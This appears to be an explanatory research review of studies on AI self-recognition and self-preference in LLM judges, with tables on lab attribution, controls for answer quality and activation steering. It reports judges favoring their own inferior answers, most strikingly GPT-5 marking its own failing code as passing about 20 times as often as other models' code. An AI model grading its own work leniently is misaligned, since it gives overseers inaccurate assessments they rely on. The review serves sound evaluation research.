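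*AwarenessBench* (2026) has a similar limitation. A model continues a short passage, and the test pairs its continuation with the original human one. The model then sees one such pair as an example, with the authors labeled Entity 1 and Entity 2, and has to match the texts in a new pair to the same authors. It could do this by comparing styles, without knowing that either entity was itself.

### Which lab?

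To test finer distinctions, Desai and colleagues collected 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 labs. Five models then had to name the developer, model family and exact version behind each text. The table shows how often they were right.

| Model naming the author | Lab: texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Lab: texts from the other eight labs | Lab: texts from its own lab | Exact version: all texts |
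|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 99.3% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 95.7% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 94.7% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 82.7% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.0% |

Fable, Opus and Argon rarely failed to identify a text from one of the three big labs. Opus even did well on the two models in the set that were released after it. The three models cited fairly consistent cues, associating GPT with hedged claims and aphorisms, Claude with dry wit and quiet endings, and Gemini with stacked adjectives and clichés. They also used punctuation, such as the spaces Claude puts around dashes. Panickssery and colleagues had removed some such clues from their summaries, which were also far shorter than most of these texts.

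Fable, Opus and Argon were each slightly less accurate on their own lab's texts than on those of the other two labs. Fable recognized every OpenAI and Google text but missed a few of Anthropic's. Sol was most accurate on OpenAI's texts, but it attributed nearly every text to either OpenAI or Anthropic.

Oddly, Opus attributed only 84% of its own texts to Anthropic, compared with at least 98% of the texts by each of the three older Claude models. Fable got 97% of Opus's texts right, and Argon, a Google model, got 96%. Opus wrote only 74 of the texts, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain, but there is no sign that it had a special ability to recognize its own style.

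The high percentages also don't measure false attributions. Fable almost never overlooked a Claude text, but when it named Anthropic in this collection, it was right only 51% of the time, because it also attributed many other labs' texts to Anthropic. When it named OpenAI, it was right 39% of the time. The Anthropic figure would be higher in a collection with fewer texts from smaller labs, which supplied 21 of the 34 models.

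One reason for these errors may be distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another. Fable, Opus and Argon attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, to Claude, and did the same with GLM-5.3, from Zhipu. Anthropic has accused both labs of distilling Claude. Fable had correctly named Moonshot for 93% of the texts by an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, so K3 seems to write more like Claude than K2.5 did. In most other cases where the models named Claude, they cited few traits specific to it, and Desai and colleagues think they were falling back on a familiar name.

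### Which version?

A lab has many models, so a model that names the right lab hasn't necessarily recognized its own writing. Even Fable identified the exact version only 10.7% of the time, and it usually named an older model from the same lab.

The errors depended heavily on how long a model had been public. Opus named the exact version for about half of the texts by three models released before mid-2025. It never named the right version for the 24 models released in 2026, which include Opus 5.5, so it never attributed its own writing to Opus 5.5. Fable did little better, identifying the version for one text out of 1,792.

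This might reflect unfamiliarity with a name more than a failure to recognize a style. A model learns mostly from text written before its release, when few people had discussed it under its final name, so Opus 5.5 may not recognize the name "Opus 5.5". GPT-5 had the same problem when it treated "gpt-5" as nonexistent. Bai and colleagues' yes/no question avoids names and is closer to testing the ability that the self-recognition hypothesis requires. Desai and colleagues did not ask it, so their results don't show how well the newest models would do on it.

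### What changed between 2025 and 2026?

The two studies conflict less than their headline numbers suggest. Bai and colleagues asked models to name the exact model that wrote a text, and the models were right 10–11% of the time. When Desai and colleagues scored answers by exact version, the three best models were right 6–11% of the time. This later task was harder because the models had no list of ten to choose from. In both studies, models attributed far too many texts to Anthropic and OpenAI.

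Scoring by lab does not fully explain the difference, though. Bai and colleagues briefly tried asking for the model family and saw no improvement. The models they tested also made nearly all their guesses from two families, so they could not have been identifying Gemini's texts, which Fable, Opus and Argon identify nearly every time. Better models are probably a large part of the reason, since detection of AI text improved steeply over the same period.

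More exposure to AI writing may also have helped, since newer models learn from a web that contains much more of it. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote 31% of the good-quality web text from August 2026. This exposure would also explain why the models recognize the big labs' writing best, and recognize versions only after they have been public for a while. A lab's style seems to carry over from one version to the next, which is how Opus could recognize the lab behind models newer than itself.

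The wording of the question may also matter. Answering yes to "did you write this?" means claiming authorship, and developers may train models not to do that. One of GPT-5's "no" answers included the explanation that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". Bai and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have suppressed self-recognition so that their models would not appear self-conscious. With the 2026 prompt, models had to identify which AI model wrote the text, so a model could name its own lab without claiming to be the author.

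A model that answers "no" out of caution may still have useful information about who wrote the text, which a count of yes and no answers cannot show. GPT-4's confidence scores in the 2024 summary experiments suggested that it had such information.

Desai and colleagues also made the models list specific features of the text, with quotations, before giving a verdict. They measured the effect on GPT-6.1 Sol when it judged whether the ideas and the prose came from a human or an AI. Sol's accuracy on ideas was 85.0% with a bare question, 92.0% with definitions added, and 96.6% when it was also asked for structured reasoning. Its accuracy on prose barely changed, from 88.3% to 88.5%. Since recognizing a lab's style depends mostly on prose, prompts that ask for evidence may explain little of the improvement in identifying labs. The researchers did not test this for lab names, but four of the models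 in the 2025 study reasoned before answering and still did not do well.

No single experiment separates these explanations. Separating them would require testing the 2025 models with the 2026 prompt and texts, and the 2026 models on the older yes/no task.

### What this means for self-preference

Bai and colleagues argued that self-recognition is unlikely to be the main cause of self-preference, because the models they tested could not recognize their own writing. They thought a judge was more likely to be responding to familiar features of style. Their argument counts against the idea that a judge works out that it wrote a text and then raises the score, but it is weaker if a judge can react to signs of its own authorship that it doesn't report when asked.

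*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests one way a model might detect its own output: by checking whether the words match what it intended to write. This suggestion comes from experiments in which researchers put words into a model's reply and tested whether the model treated them as intended. A judge evaluating its own output usually generated it in an earlier, separate run, so it has no record of what it intended and must rely on the text itself.

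The 2026 results make it more plausible that a judge could recognize its lab's style, but they don't show that recognizing it changes a score. A footnote by Desai and colleagues could easily mislead readers on this point. They report that two models scored GPT-6.1 Sol's stories above Claude Opus 5.5's, and conclude that the models' recognition of their own writing had minimal effect. The two models seem to be Opus and Sol themselves, tested on 200 recent stories. If these scores were ratings of quality, Opus would have preferred a rival's work to its own.

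The test asked whether a person or an AI had supplied each story's words and ideas, and the reported results are the percentages each model got right, so the footnote most likely means that both models were better at classifying Sol's stories. That is some evidence that Opus has no special advantage in detecting its own writing as AI, which fits its results on lab names. It is not evidence about self-preference, because neither model had to say which story was better.

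## Does the link survive controls for answer quality?

Panickssery and colleagues could not tell whether a model preferred an individual summary of its own because it was better or because the model was biased. This matters for their hypothesis because self-recognition can explain only the preference that remains after accounting for good answers and ordinary misjudgment.

### Why a win rate proves so little

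In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models answered 620 questions from practicing US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote each one. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time, and Qwen 3.8 27B did so 18.8% of the time. The eight judges together also ranked Opus's answers best and Qwen's worst, so both models' rankings of their own answers were largely accurate. Win rate alone is therefore misleading, because it makes Opus look extremely biased and Qwen look fair.

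The researchers therefore compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave that answer. By this measure, all eight judges favored themselves, with an average gap of 1.22 places. The largest gap was 2.94 places, for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers about 1.7 on average while the others ranked them about 4.7. Opus ranked its own answers about 1.0 and the others ranked them about 2.0, a gap of 0.97. Qwen ranked its own answers about 6.7 and the others ranked them about 7.0, a gap of 0.32.

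Comparing verdicts on the same answer removes differences in quality between answers, but not differences in skill between judges. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would put its own at 4.5 on average. If the other judges put that answer at 7, the random judge would seem to favor itself by 2.5 places. Such noise could explain Qwen's small gap but not Sol's, because it would pull Sol's answers toward the middle, and Sol put them near the top. But the outside judges were all language models, and physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so some of Sol's high rankings of its own answers might have been correct.

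*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) warns that developers may deploy a biased judge because they assume that a capable model is objective. Testing judges only on pairs of equal quality would avoid the problem, but someone would still have to decide which answers are equal.

### Outside judges as a stand-in for quality

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used a panel of other models to estimate quality. (They are a different team from Chen, Wei and colleagues, who used questions with checkable answers.) They assume that a judge's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus a bonus, b, that the judge gives only to its own text. If δ is the difference in quality between the judge's answer and a rival's, the judge chooses its own with probability σ(δ + b). Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number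 into a probability. An unbiased judge would choose the same answer with probability σ(δ). Their measure of self-preference, the DBG score, is the average difference between the two:

DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)].

Suppose the bonus is 0.5. If the answers are equally good, the judge chooses its own answer 62% of the time instead of 50%. If its answer is much better, with δ = 3, the probability rises only from 95% to 97%. The same bonus changes the judge's choices less when the answers are far apart in quality.

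Nobody can observe σ(δ) directly, so the researchers estimated it from the majority vote of three "gold" judges: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In one comparison, Qwen 2.5 72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time, while the gold judges preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. If anything, Qwen underrated its own answers, even though it chose them more than half the time.

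As a check on the gold judges, people compared 100 pairs of answers by two Llama models. The people preferred the larger model's answer in 63 pairs and the gold judges did in 66, but people and judges agreed on only 74 pairs. With those win rates, they would agree on about 54 by chance. The gold judges are therefore good at estimating an average win rate, but less reliable at picking the better of two particular answers.

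A poor judge can also have a high DBG score without favoring itself. Qwen 2.5 0.5B scored 41.7 points when it compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B. If the gold judges preferred Qwen's answers 8% of the time and Qwen guessed at random, it would choose its own answers 50% of the time and score 42.

The same problem affects an experiment on style. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the answers of two models in the same "attractive" style, and the DBG score of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The score should fall if the judge had been favoring its own style, but a guessing judge's score would also fall if the rewriting made the two answers more equal in quality.

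### Two kinds of error

Roytburg and colleagues set out to separate self-preference from poor judging. They start by splitting the bias into two parts:

Bias = (1 − Acc) · ILSP − Acc · (1 − LSP).

Acc is the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer really is better. ILSP (illegitimate self-preference) is the average probability that the judge chooses its own answer when that answer is worse. It is the harmful rate described earlier, measured with probabilities instead of verdicts. LSP (legitimate self-preference) is the same average when the judge's answer is better.

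Suppose a judge's answer is better in 60% of pairs, and the judge chooses its own answer with probability 0.9 when that answer is better and 0.5 when it is worse. The share of pairs in which it wrongly chooses its own answer is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and the share in which it wrongly chooses the other answer is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Its bias is the difference, 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14. This equals the 74% of pairs in which it chooses its own answer minus the 60% in which its answer is better.

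The two kinds of error can cancel out. If the judge chose its better answers only two-thirds of the time, the second term would also be 0.20 and its bias would be zero, even though it would still choose its own worse answer half the time. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on ILSP.

But random guessing also produces an ILSP of 0.5, and a judge may well be guessing on questions that were too hard for it to answer.

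### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

The researchers control for answer quality by substituting a proxy answer for the judge's own. Suppose a judge gets a mathematics problem wrong and a reference model gets it right. The judge compares the two answers and gives its own a probability of 0.50. The researchers then replace the judge's answer with a wrong answer from a third model and repeat the comparison. If the judge gives the third model's answer 0.45, only 0.05 of the original 0.50 is specific to the judge's own text. The other 0.45 is an error the judge also makes when judging the third model's answer.

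When several other models had also given an inferior answer, the researchers averaged the judge's scores for those answers. They ran every comparison in both orders and used a paired t-test to check whether the judge scored its own inferior answers higher than the proxies.

They applied this control to four earlier studies: the mathematics, code and multiple-choice tests of Chen, Wei and colleagues; the open-ended tests of Chen, Wang and colleagues; the news summaries of Panickssery and colleagues; and the reading questions of Mahbub and Feng. Across 37,448 pairs, an average of 89.6% of the measured harmful self-preference also appeared when the inferior answer came from another model instead of the judge. About half of the experiments lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no excess preference or a negative one.

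The table shows a few of the results. The third column is the first minus the second, in percentage points. AlpacaEval is a set of open-ended instructions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

| Judge and dataset | Score for its own inferior answer | Score for another model's inferior answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, CNN summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN summaries | 46.8% | 69.0% | −22.2 |
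| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |

Qwen 2.5 0.5B seems to have been guessing, which would explain its very large DBG score. The larger judges in the table behaved differently. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, chose its own wrong answers on MMLU nearly two-thirds of the time, and this preference was considerably weaker when the wrong answer came from another model.

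The 89.6% figure matches the unweighted average of the percentage reductions for 50 combinations of judge and dataset, excluding the news summaries, and those reductions vary widely. Some exceed 100% because the judge favored other models' wrong answers over its own. On MMLU, the reduction was 167% for Llama 3.2 3B and 64% for Llama 3.3 70B. The 70B model still favored its own wrong answers by 23 points, even though the two reductions average 116%, which would imply that no bias was left.

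### The 2024 summaries, tested again

The results for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 appear to refute the 2024 study. On CNN articles, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries an average score of 49.2%, about what guessing would produce, and scored inferior summaries by other models 17.8 points higher. The XSUM results were similar. GPT-4 scored its own inferior summaries 22.8 points lower than those by other models, and GPT-3.5 scored its own 19.8 points lower.

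But the re-test has several weaknesses. The CNN result for GPT-4 rests on only 59 summaries. The researchers used GPT-5 to decide which summaries were inferior, after checking its prompt against a small number of human judgments. GPT-4 may simply have different taste from GPT-5. Its score of 67% for the proxy summaries means that it usually preferred them to summaries GPT-5 thought were better.

The proxy summaries may also have been better than GPT-4's. They came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all newer than GPT-4. A proxy summary only had to lose to the same reference summary that GPT-4's lost to, and it could have lost by a smaller margin. GPT-4 might then have preferred the proxies because they were better, which would hide a modest bias toward its own summaries.

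The summaries provide no good evidence of harmful self-preference in the original GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The re-test didn't include the fine-tuned models, so it doesn't affect the finding that GPT-3.5 favored its own summaries more after it was trained to recognize them.

### The bias that remains

On MMLU, seven of the 11 judges still showed a statistically significant preference for their own wrong answers, as did five of the eight judges on AlpacaEval. Roytburg and colleagues were surprised to find so much self-preference on MMLU, which has objective answers. They suggest that training may have led models to favor certain styles of persuasion, which then appear in the models' explanations of their answers.

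The judge may also be answering the question again, as a reader suggested about the 2024 summaries, and repeating its earlier mistake. If it arrives at C again, it will prefer an explanation of C to one of B, whoever wrote them. To test this, the researchers kept only the proxies that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge. Across the mathematics, code and multiple-choice tests, the excess for Qwen 2.5 32B barely changed, from 11.6 to 11.8 points. It fell from 12.8 to 7.9 for Qwen 2.5 72B and rose from 4.4 to 13.5 for Llama 3.3 70B. Agreement on the final answer therefore cannot explain all of the preference in these three judges. They must have been responding to something in the reasoning or wording, or to a sign that the text was their own.

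Chen, Wei and colleagues had reported that judges favor themselves less if they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. With proxy answers as a control, writing out the reasoning reduced self-preference in only some of the judges. Excess self-preference fell from 23.3 to 9.7 points for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU, but rose from 9.4 to 18.9 points for Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics problems.

### Could the control hide real bias?

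If a judge also favors models from its own family, subtracting the scores of proxy answers from that family would remove real favoritism along with ordinary error. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by excluding all proxies from the judge's developer, and the results barely changed.

This check would miss similarities between models from different companies, such as the apparent resemblance between Kimi K3's writing and Claude's. If a judge favors anything that resembles its own writing, it could also favor a proxy from another developer, and the control would then underestimate the bias.

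Differences in quality could push the result in either direction. The matching seems to have worked well on average, since the judges and their proxies had similar win rates against the same reference models (correlation 0.85). But two inferior answers to the same question may still not be equally bad, especially in open-ended writing. Strong judges also make few mistakes to study. The 20-point excess for Qwen 2.5 72B in mathematics, for example, is based on 20 wrong answers.

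The control measures preference but not recognition, since the researchers never asked a judge who wrote a text. An excess could mean that the judge recognized its own answer, found the wording familiar, or found the reasoning convincing. Where the excess is zero, there is no harmful self-preference for recognition to explain.

The researchers also measured the judges' uncertainty using Shannon entropy, which is highest when a judge gives both answers a probability of 0.5 and zero when it is certain. Judges were about as uncertain when comparing their own inferior answers as when comparing proxies. The researchers took this as evidence against judges responding in a special way to their own text. But entropy is the same whether a judge gives its own answer a probability of 0.7 or 0.3, so it can't show whether the judge favors or rejects that answer.

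### Judging against yes/no criteria

Pombal and colleagues reached a very different result, at least for GPT-5. They tested 12 judges, including versions of Gemma 3, Llama 4, Qwen 3 and Claude 4.5. Each judge read one output at a time and decided whether it met a single criterion, so there was no position bias between rival answers.

In two of the three benchmarks, a program can check every criterion. IFEval contains 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and its criteria are unit tests, each of which runs the code on a particular input and checks the result. The judge had to predict whether the code would pass each test.

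To measure self-preference, the researchers counted how often the judge wrongly marked criteria as met when an output had failed them. They then divided the judge's error rate on its own output by its average error rate on the output of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

GPT-5's code failed 337 of the unit tests, and GPT-5 marked 128 (38.0%) of those failures as passes. That is about 20 times the average rate at which it made the same mistake on failures by unrelated models (1.9%). GPT-5 was the most accurate judge on this benchmark, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so a judge can be very accurate overall and still miss many of its own errors.

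The other judges had much lower ratios on the same benchmark. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-120B scored 6.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.8, and Gemma 3 27B scored 1.03. Qwen 3 235B scored 0.83, so it was slightly stricter with its own code, though the difference could be chance.

The evidence from IFEval is weak. GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.47, but it failed only 32 instructions and wrongly passed seven, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53. Only two of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. When the researchers had the open-weight judges compare pairs of IFEval answers instead, self-preference was significantly more severe. They suggest that a judge may find it easier to identify its own answer when a rival's answer is beside it.

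HealthBench, the third benchmark, has no program to check its criteria, so the researchers used the majority vote of five judges as the reference. GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, while both Llama models had ratios below 1. One of the five judges was GPT-oss-120B, which may share some of GPT-5's preferences. When the researchers rebuilt the reference without it, GPT-5's ratio rose to 1.67. Self-preference tended to be stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals, where a verdict depends more on opinion.

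### Are GPT-5's mistakes just harder to spot?

GPT-5's code rarely fails a test, and when it does, the error is probably subtle, while a weaker model's errors may be obvious. GPT-5 could therefore miss a larger share of its own errors than of the weaker model's without favoring itself.

To control for this, Pombal and colleagues first grouped the programs by how accurately the 12 judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratios in the four groups, from hardest to easiest, were 13.7, 14.7, 7.4 and 0. The bias therefore persisted among programs of similar difficulty, except in the easiest group. The result for GPT-oss-120B held up less well, as its ratio fell from 6.0 to 1.1 in the hardest group.

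They also compared GPT-5 with one strong model at a time, using only the unit tests that both models had failed. GPT-5 was 7.1 times as likely to pass its own failing code as GPT-oss-120B's, 5.5 times as likely as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12.3 times as likely as Qwen 3 235B's. Each comparison used only 209 to 247 tests, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the lower bounds of the confidence intervals are all about 3 or higher.

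This is good evidence that the difficulty of the tests doesn't explain the result. But one program may fail a test because of a subtle error in an edge case, and the other because it doesn't work at all. Also, if GPT-5 misunderstood the problem when it wrote the code, it may misunderstand it in the same way when it checks the code, and conclude that the code is correct. It would then be lenient with its own work without recognizing it as its own. Restricting the comparison to programs with the same error, as Roytburg and colleagues did for final answers, would help rule this out.

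An experiment with a committee of judges suggests that difficulty explains part of GPT-5's ratio. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3 235B judged code by majority vote. The committee was 4.2 times as likely to pass GPT-5's failing code as that of unrelated models, compared with 20 times for GPT-5 alone. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so whenever the committee passed GPT-5's failing code, at least two other judges had made the same mistake. GPT-5's errors must therefore be unusually hard for other models to spot too.

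The committee is a partial remedy. It reduced the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's code from 1.8 to 1.3, and it judged Gemma's and Llama's code more strictly than code from unrelated models. On IFEval, it made no clear difference for any member.

The results by length also suggest that difficulty matters. When the researchers divided each judge's own programs into four groups by length, the overall ratio was 0.9 for the shortest group and 5.3 for the longest. Longer code is harder to check, and judges may be more likely to assume their own program is correct when they can't follow every step.

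Self-recognition alone also does not easily explain the results for model families. GPT-5 was 11.9 times as likely to pass failing code from GPT-oss-120B as failing code from unrelated models. GPT-oss-120B was 9.0 times as likely to pass GPT-5's failing code, compared with 6.0 times for its own. This could be because the two models program in similar ways or because GPT-5's errors are hard to spot.

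### How the two studies fit together

The two studies disagree less than their main figures suggest. Roytburg and colleagues report differences and Pombal and colleagues report ratios, but the differences can be converted to ratios. On MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers a score of 65.4% and other models' wrong answers 42.1%, a ratio of 1.55. The ratio for Qwen 2.5 72B was 1.45. Many of the ratios on LiveCodeBench are in the same range. Gemma 3 27B's ratio of 1.03 means that it was about 97% as lenient toward other models' failing code as toward its own.

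GPT-5 is the exception. Even in the comparison with the lowest ratio, 5.5, only about 18% of its leniency toward its own failures extended to the other model's failures on the same tests. Roytburg and colleagues used GPT-5 to assess summaries but didn't test it for self-preference. Their average comes mostly from small and medium-sized open-weight models released in 2024, so it is a poor guide to GPT-5.

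Controlling for quality removes most of the apparent bias in many judges, including some that had seemed among the most biased. It leaves a moderate bias in some larger judges and a very large one in GPT-5 when it checks code.

### Is the remaining bias tied to recognition?

Only Pombal and colleagues tested this directly. They asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each output, then calculated the self-preference ratio separately for the outputs each judge recognized as its own and those it did not. They did not include GPT-5 or the Claude models, so the test cannot explain GPT-5's ratio of 20.

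| Benchmark | Ratio when the judge recognized its output | Ratio when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| IFEval | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench | 1.01 | 0.78 |

On LiveCodeBench, when the judges recognized their own failing code, they were nearly twice as lenient with it as with other models' failing code, and when they did not recognize it, they were stricter. This is the best evidence that the link between recognition and self-preference survives when a program determines which code is wrong. On IFEval the confidence intervals overlap, so there may be no difference. On HealthBench the judges were stricter with their own output when they failed to recognize it, but treated output they recognized about the same as other models'.

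In the LiveCodeBench result, overrating the code could be what leads the judge to claim it as its own, instead of recognition leading to the overrating. A judge that mistakenly believes some code works will mark it as passing, and may also be more willing to claim it. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* reports that models' choices about authorship and quality are closely correlated in pairwise tests, with one accounting for 61–89% of the variation in the other, depending on the kind of task.

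Pooling the nine judges is also a problem because their individual ratios ranged from 0.83 to nearly 6. If the judges that favor themselves most also claim authorship most often, the pooled figures would differ even if recognition had no effect within any one judge.

The researchers also tested whether familiar wording could explain the bias. They divided all the outputs into four groups by their perplexity for each judge, to compare the judge's own output with other output about equally familiar to it. If familiarity fully explained the bias, the ratio within each group should be close to 1. In the lowest-perplexity group, it was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval.

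Familiarity therefore doesn't seem to account for all of the self-preference on code, although the confidence interval for that ratio is wide, from 1.10 to 2.61. The group also covers a quarter of all outputs, so a judge's own code may still be the most familiar code in it. On the other two benchmarks, little or no bias remained among similarly familiar outputs. The groups with higher perplexity contain too few of the judges' own outputs to test this reliably. In one of them, the ratio was 17.6, with a confidence interval from 0 to 44.

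## What happens when training or steering changes self-recognition?

Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's verdicts on output it recognized as its own with its verdicts on output it did not, but they did not try to change what the judge recognized. A stronger test is to change recognition and measure what else changes. Panickssery and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 500 articles. Other researchers have since looked for the internal signal behind a model's claims of authorship and strengthened or weakened it, which gives them almost complete control over those claims. However, these studies did not measure preference, and the one study that steered preference did not test whether recognition changed too.

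### The ability appears after pretraining

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) tested a small chat model from Meta and its base model. (This is Nina Panickssery, not the Panickssery who led the summary study.) A base model has only learned to predict text, most of it written by people. Developers turn it into a chat model through post-training, which teaches it to answer as an assistant.

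In the paired test, the chat model saw its own text beside one by a person or another model and had to pick the one it had written. It did well at first, partly because its texts were usually longer and it used length as a clue. With all texts trimmed to the same length, it could still tell its own from human ones but mostly failed against other chat models, so it may have been recognizing chat-model writing in general.

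In the single-text test, the model was asked whether it had written a text and answered yes or no. The table shows how often it gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the human-written one, so 50% is chance.

| Type of text | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| CNN news summaries | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| XSUM news summaries | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Summaries and extracts from Wikipedia | 52.3% | 49.5% |
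| Continuations of Reddit posts, laws and other texts | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model beat chance on everything except the Wikipedia texts, and the base model never did. The base model's answers also depended on length, but it attributed the longer text to someone else. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat model probably learned what its own writing is like from exposure to it during post-training.

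The model does not seem to have relied on perplexity to recognize its own text. Among the continuations, its own text had lower perplexity than the human text in 99% of pairs, so always choosing the lower-perplexity text would have given a nearly perfect score. But its choices were almost uncorrelated with perplexity (−0.04), and the correlation was no higher than 0.16 in any comparison. This fits poorly with the theory that familiar wording causes both recognition and preference, at least in this model. Perplexity could still affect which text it prefers.

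G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for self-recognition without asking models whether they wrote a text. They measured entropy, here a model's uncertainty about the next token, as the model read replies. Each of five chat models was more certain when reading its own replies than when reading the other four models' replies to the same questions. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such gap. The gap was also missing in chat models with about 2 billion parameters and was largest in those with about 70 billion.

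OLMo 3, an open model, has public versions from each stage of its training, so the researchers could see when the gap appeared. The base model showed no gap. After fine-tuning on example replies, the model was more certain about its own text, but only when that text was in the assistant's turn of a conversation. Training on pairs of better and worse replies extended the effect to text in the user's turn, where the answers a judge compares normally appear. Reinforcement learning then widened the gap.

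The first two of those stages use text that the model being trained did not write. So a model may not need practice with its own output to develop this sensitivity, contrary to what Ackerman and Panickssery suggest. But the two studies measure different things, and a model that is more certain when reading its own text will not necessarily answer "yes" when asked whether it wrote that text.

### The model recognizes a character

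In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B one short news summary at a time and asked who wrote it. The model was right 90% of the time on 20 of its own summaries and 20 human ones. It gave "Me" an average probability of 0.85 on its own summaries and 0.16 on the human ones.

G. then told the model to write summaries in character, for example as a librarian or a pirate. When it returned to its ordinary assistant role, it gave "Me" a probability of 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's, although it had written both. When told to judge as a pirate, it readily claimed the pirate's. It also claimed summaries by its base model about as confidently as its own. G. calls this "Assistant-recognition" because the model picks out the default character that post-training gave it. Whether a judge recognizes its own text could therefore depend on the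 roles that the writing and judging prompts assign.

The model firmly classified well-known text, such as Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence, as not its own, even though it could predict the next word very easily. Familiar wording alone is evidently not enough to make the model classify a text as its own.

### How steering works

A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and passes it through a stack of layers that each add something to it. Researchers can record these numbers or change them partway through a run without changing the model's trained weights.

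Researchers find a direction for authorship by averaging the activations from cases where the model correctly classifies a text as its own, then subtracting the average from cases where it correctly classifies a text as someone else's. For example, if each activation had only two numbers and these averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the difference would be (2, 0). Scaling it to a length of 1 gives the direction (1, 0).

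Suppose the model is reading a new text and its activation is (0.5, 2). Adding four times the direction gives (4.5, 2), which should push the model toward claiming it wrote the text. Subtracting the same amount gives (−3.5, 2), which should push it toward denying that it did. Removing the direction altogether gives (0, 2), so the first number no longer carries any information.

Ackerman and Panickssery built their direction from 290 pairs of texts, each with one by the model and one by a person, for which the model had identified both authors correctly. They varied the wording and order of the answer options and subtracted the parts of the direction that merely made the model more likely to output particular answers, such as "A", "Yes" or "Me".

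### Turning claims of authorship up and down

Adding the direction near the middle of the model, at the right strength, made the model claim to have written every text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. One steered version said it had written a news report about election lawsuits. Another chose "I am" when asked who Tesla's robot Optimus Prime is, so the direction seems to concern more than authorship. Adding it had no effect on an unrelated yes/no task, though subtracting it had a modest one, so the direction doesn't just make the model more likely to agree.

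Forcing an answer does not show that the model normally answers this way. When the researchers removed the direction just before the model answered, claims of authorship fell from about 50% to under 30%, and answers to unrelated questions did not change. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction to claim authorship. But the claims fell regardless of who had written the text, so the result is little evidence of how the model tells the authors apart.

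A better test is to remove the direction only from the text the model is reading. In the single-text test, this made the model less confident in the right answer in 56% to 58% of cases, where 50% would mean no effect. So the direction probably carries some of the evidence the model uses, but not much of it.

The researchers also tried the reverse, adding the direction to the words of a text instead of the answer. The model became more likely to claim that text as its own, and when it had to choose between two texts, the researchers could make it switch its choice. This comes closest to what a test of the self-recognition hypothesis requires, which is a text that the model recognizes as its own for reasons the experimenter controls.

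However, the texts that activated the direction most strongly were cheerful and supportive, and those that activated it least were unpleasant or technical, so the direction may partly represent nice, assistant-like prose. If adding it to a text made a judge prefer that text, the cause might be self-recognition or a preference for that kind of prose.

G. got similarly large effects in the 70-billion-parameter model by steering along a direction related to entropy. Steering strongly one way raised the probability of "Me" to about 0.99 for both the model's own summaries and human ones, and steering strongly the other way lowered it to about 0.05 for both. Steering worked best when applied to the words before the summary. When G. steered only the summary, in either direction, the model stopped answering "Me" for its own summaries. G. searched at length for the circuit responsible but did not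 identify it, and concluded that several mechanisms contribute.

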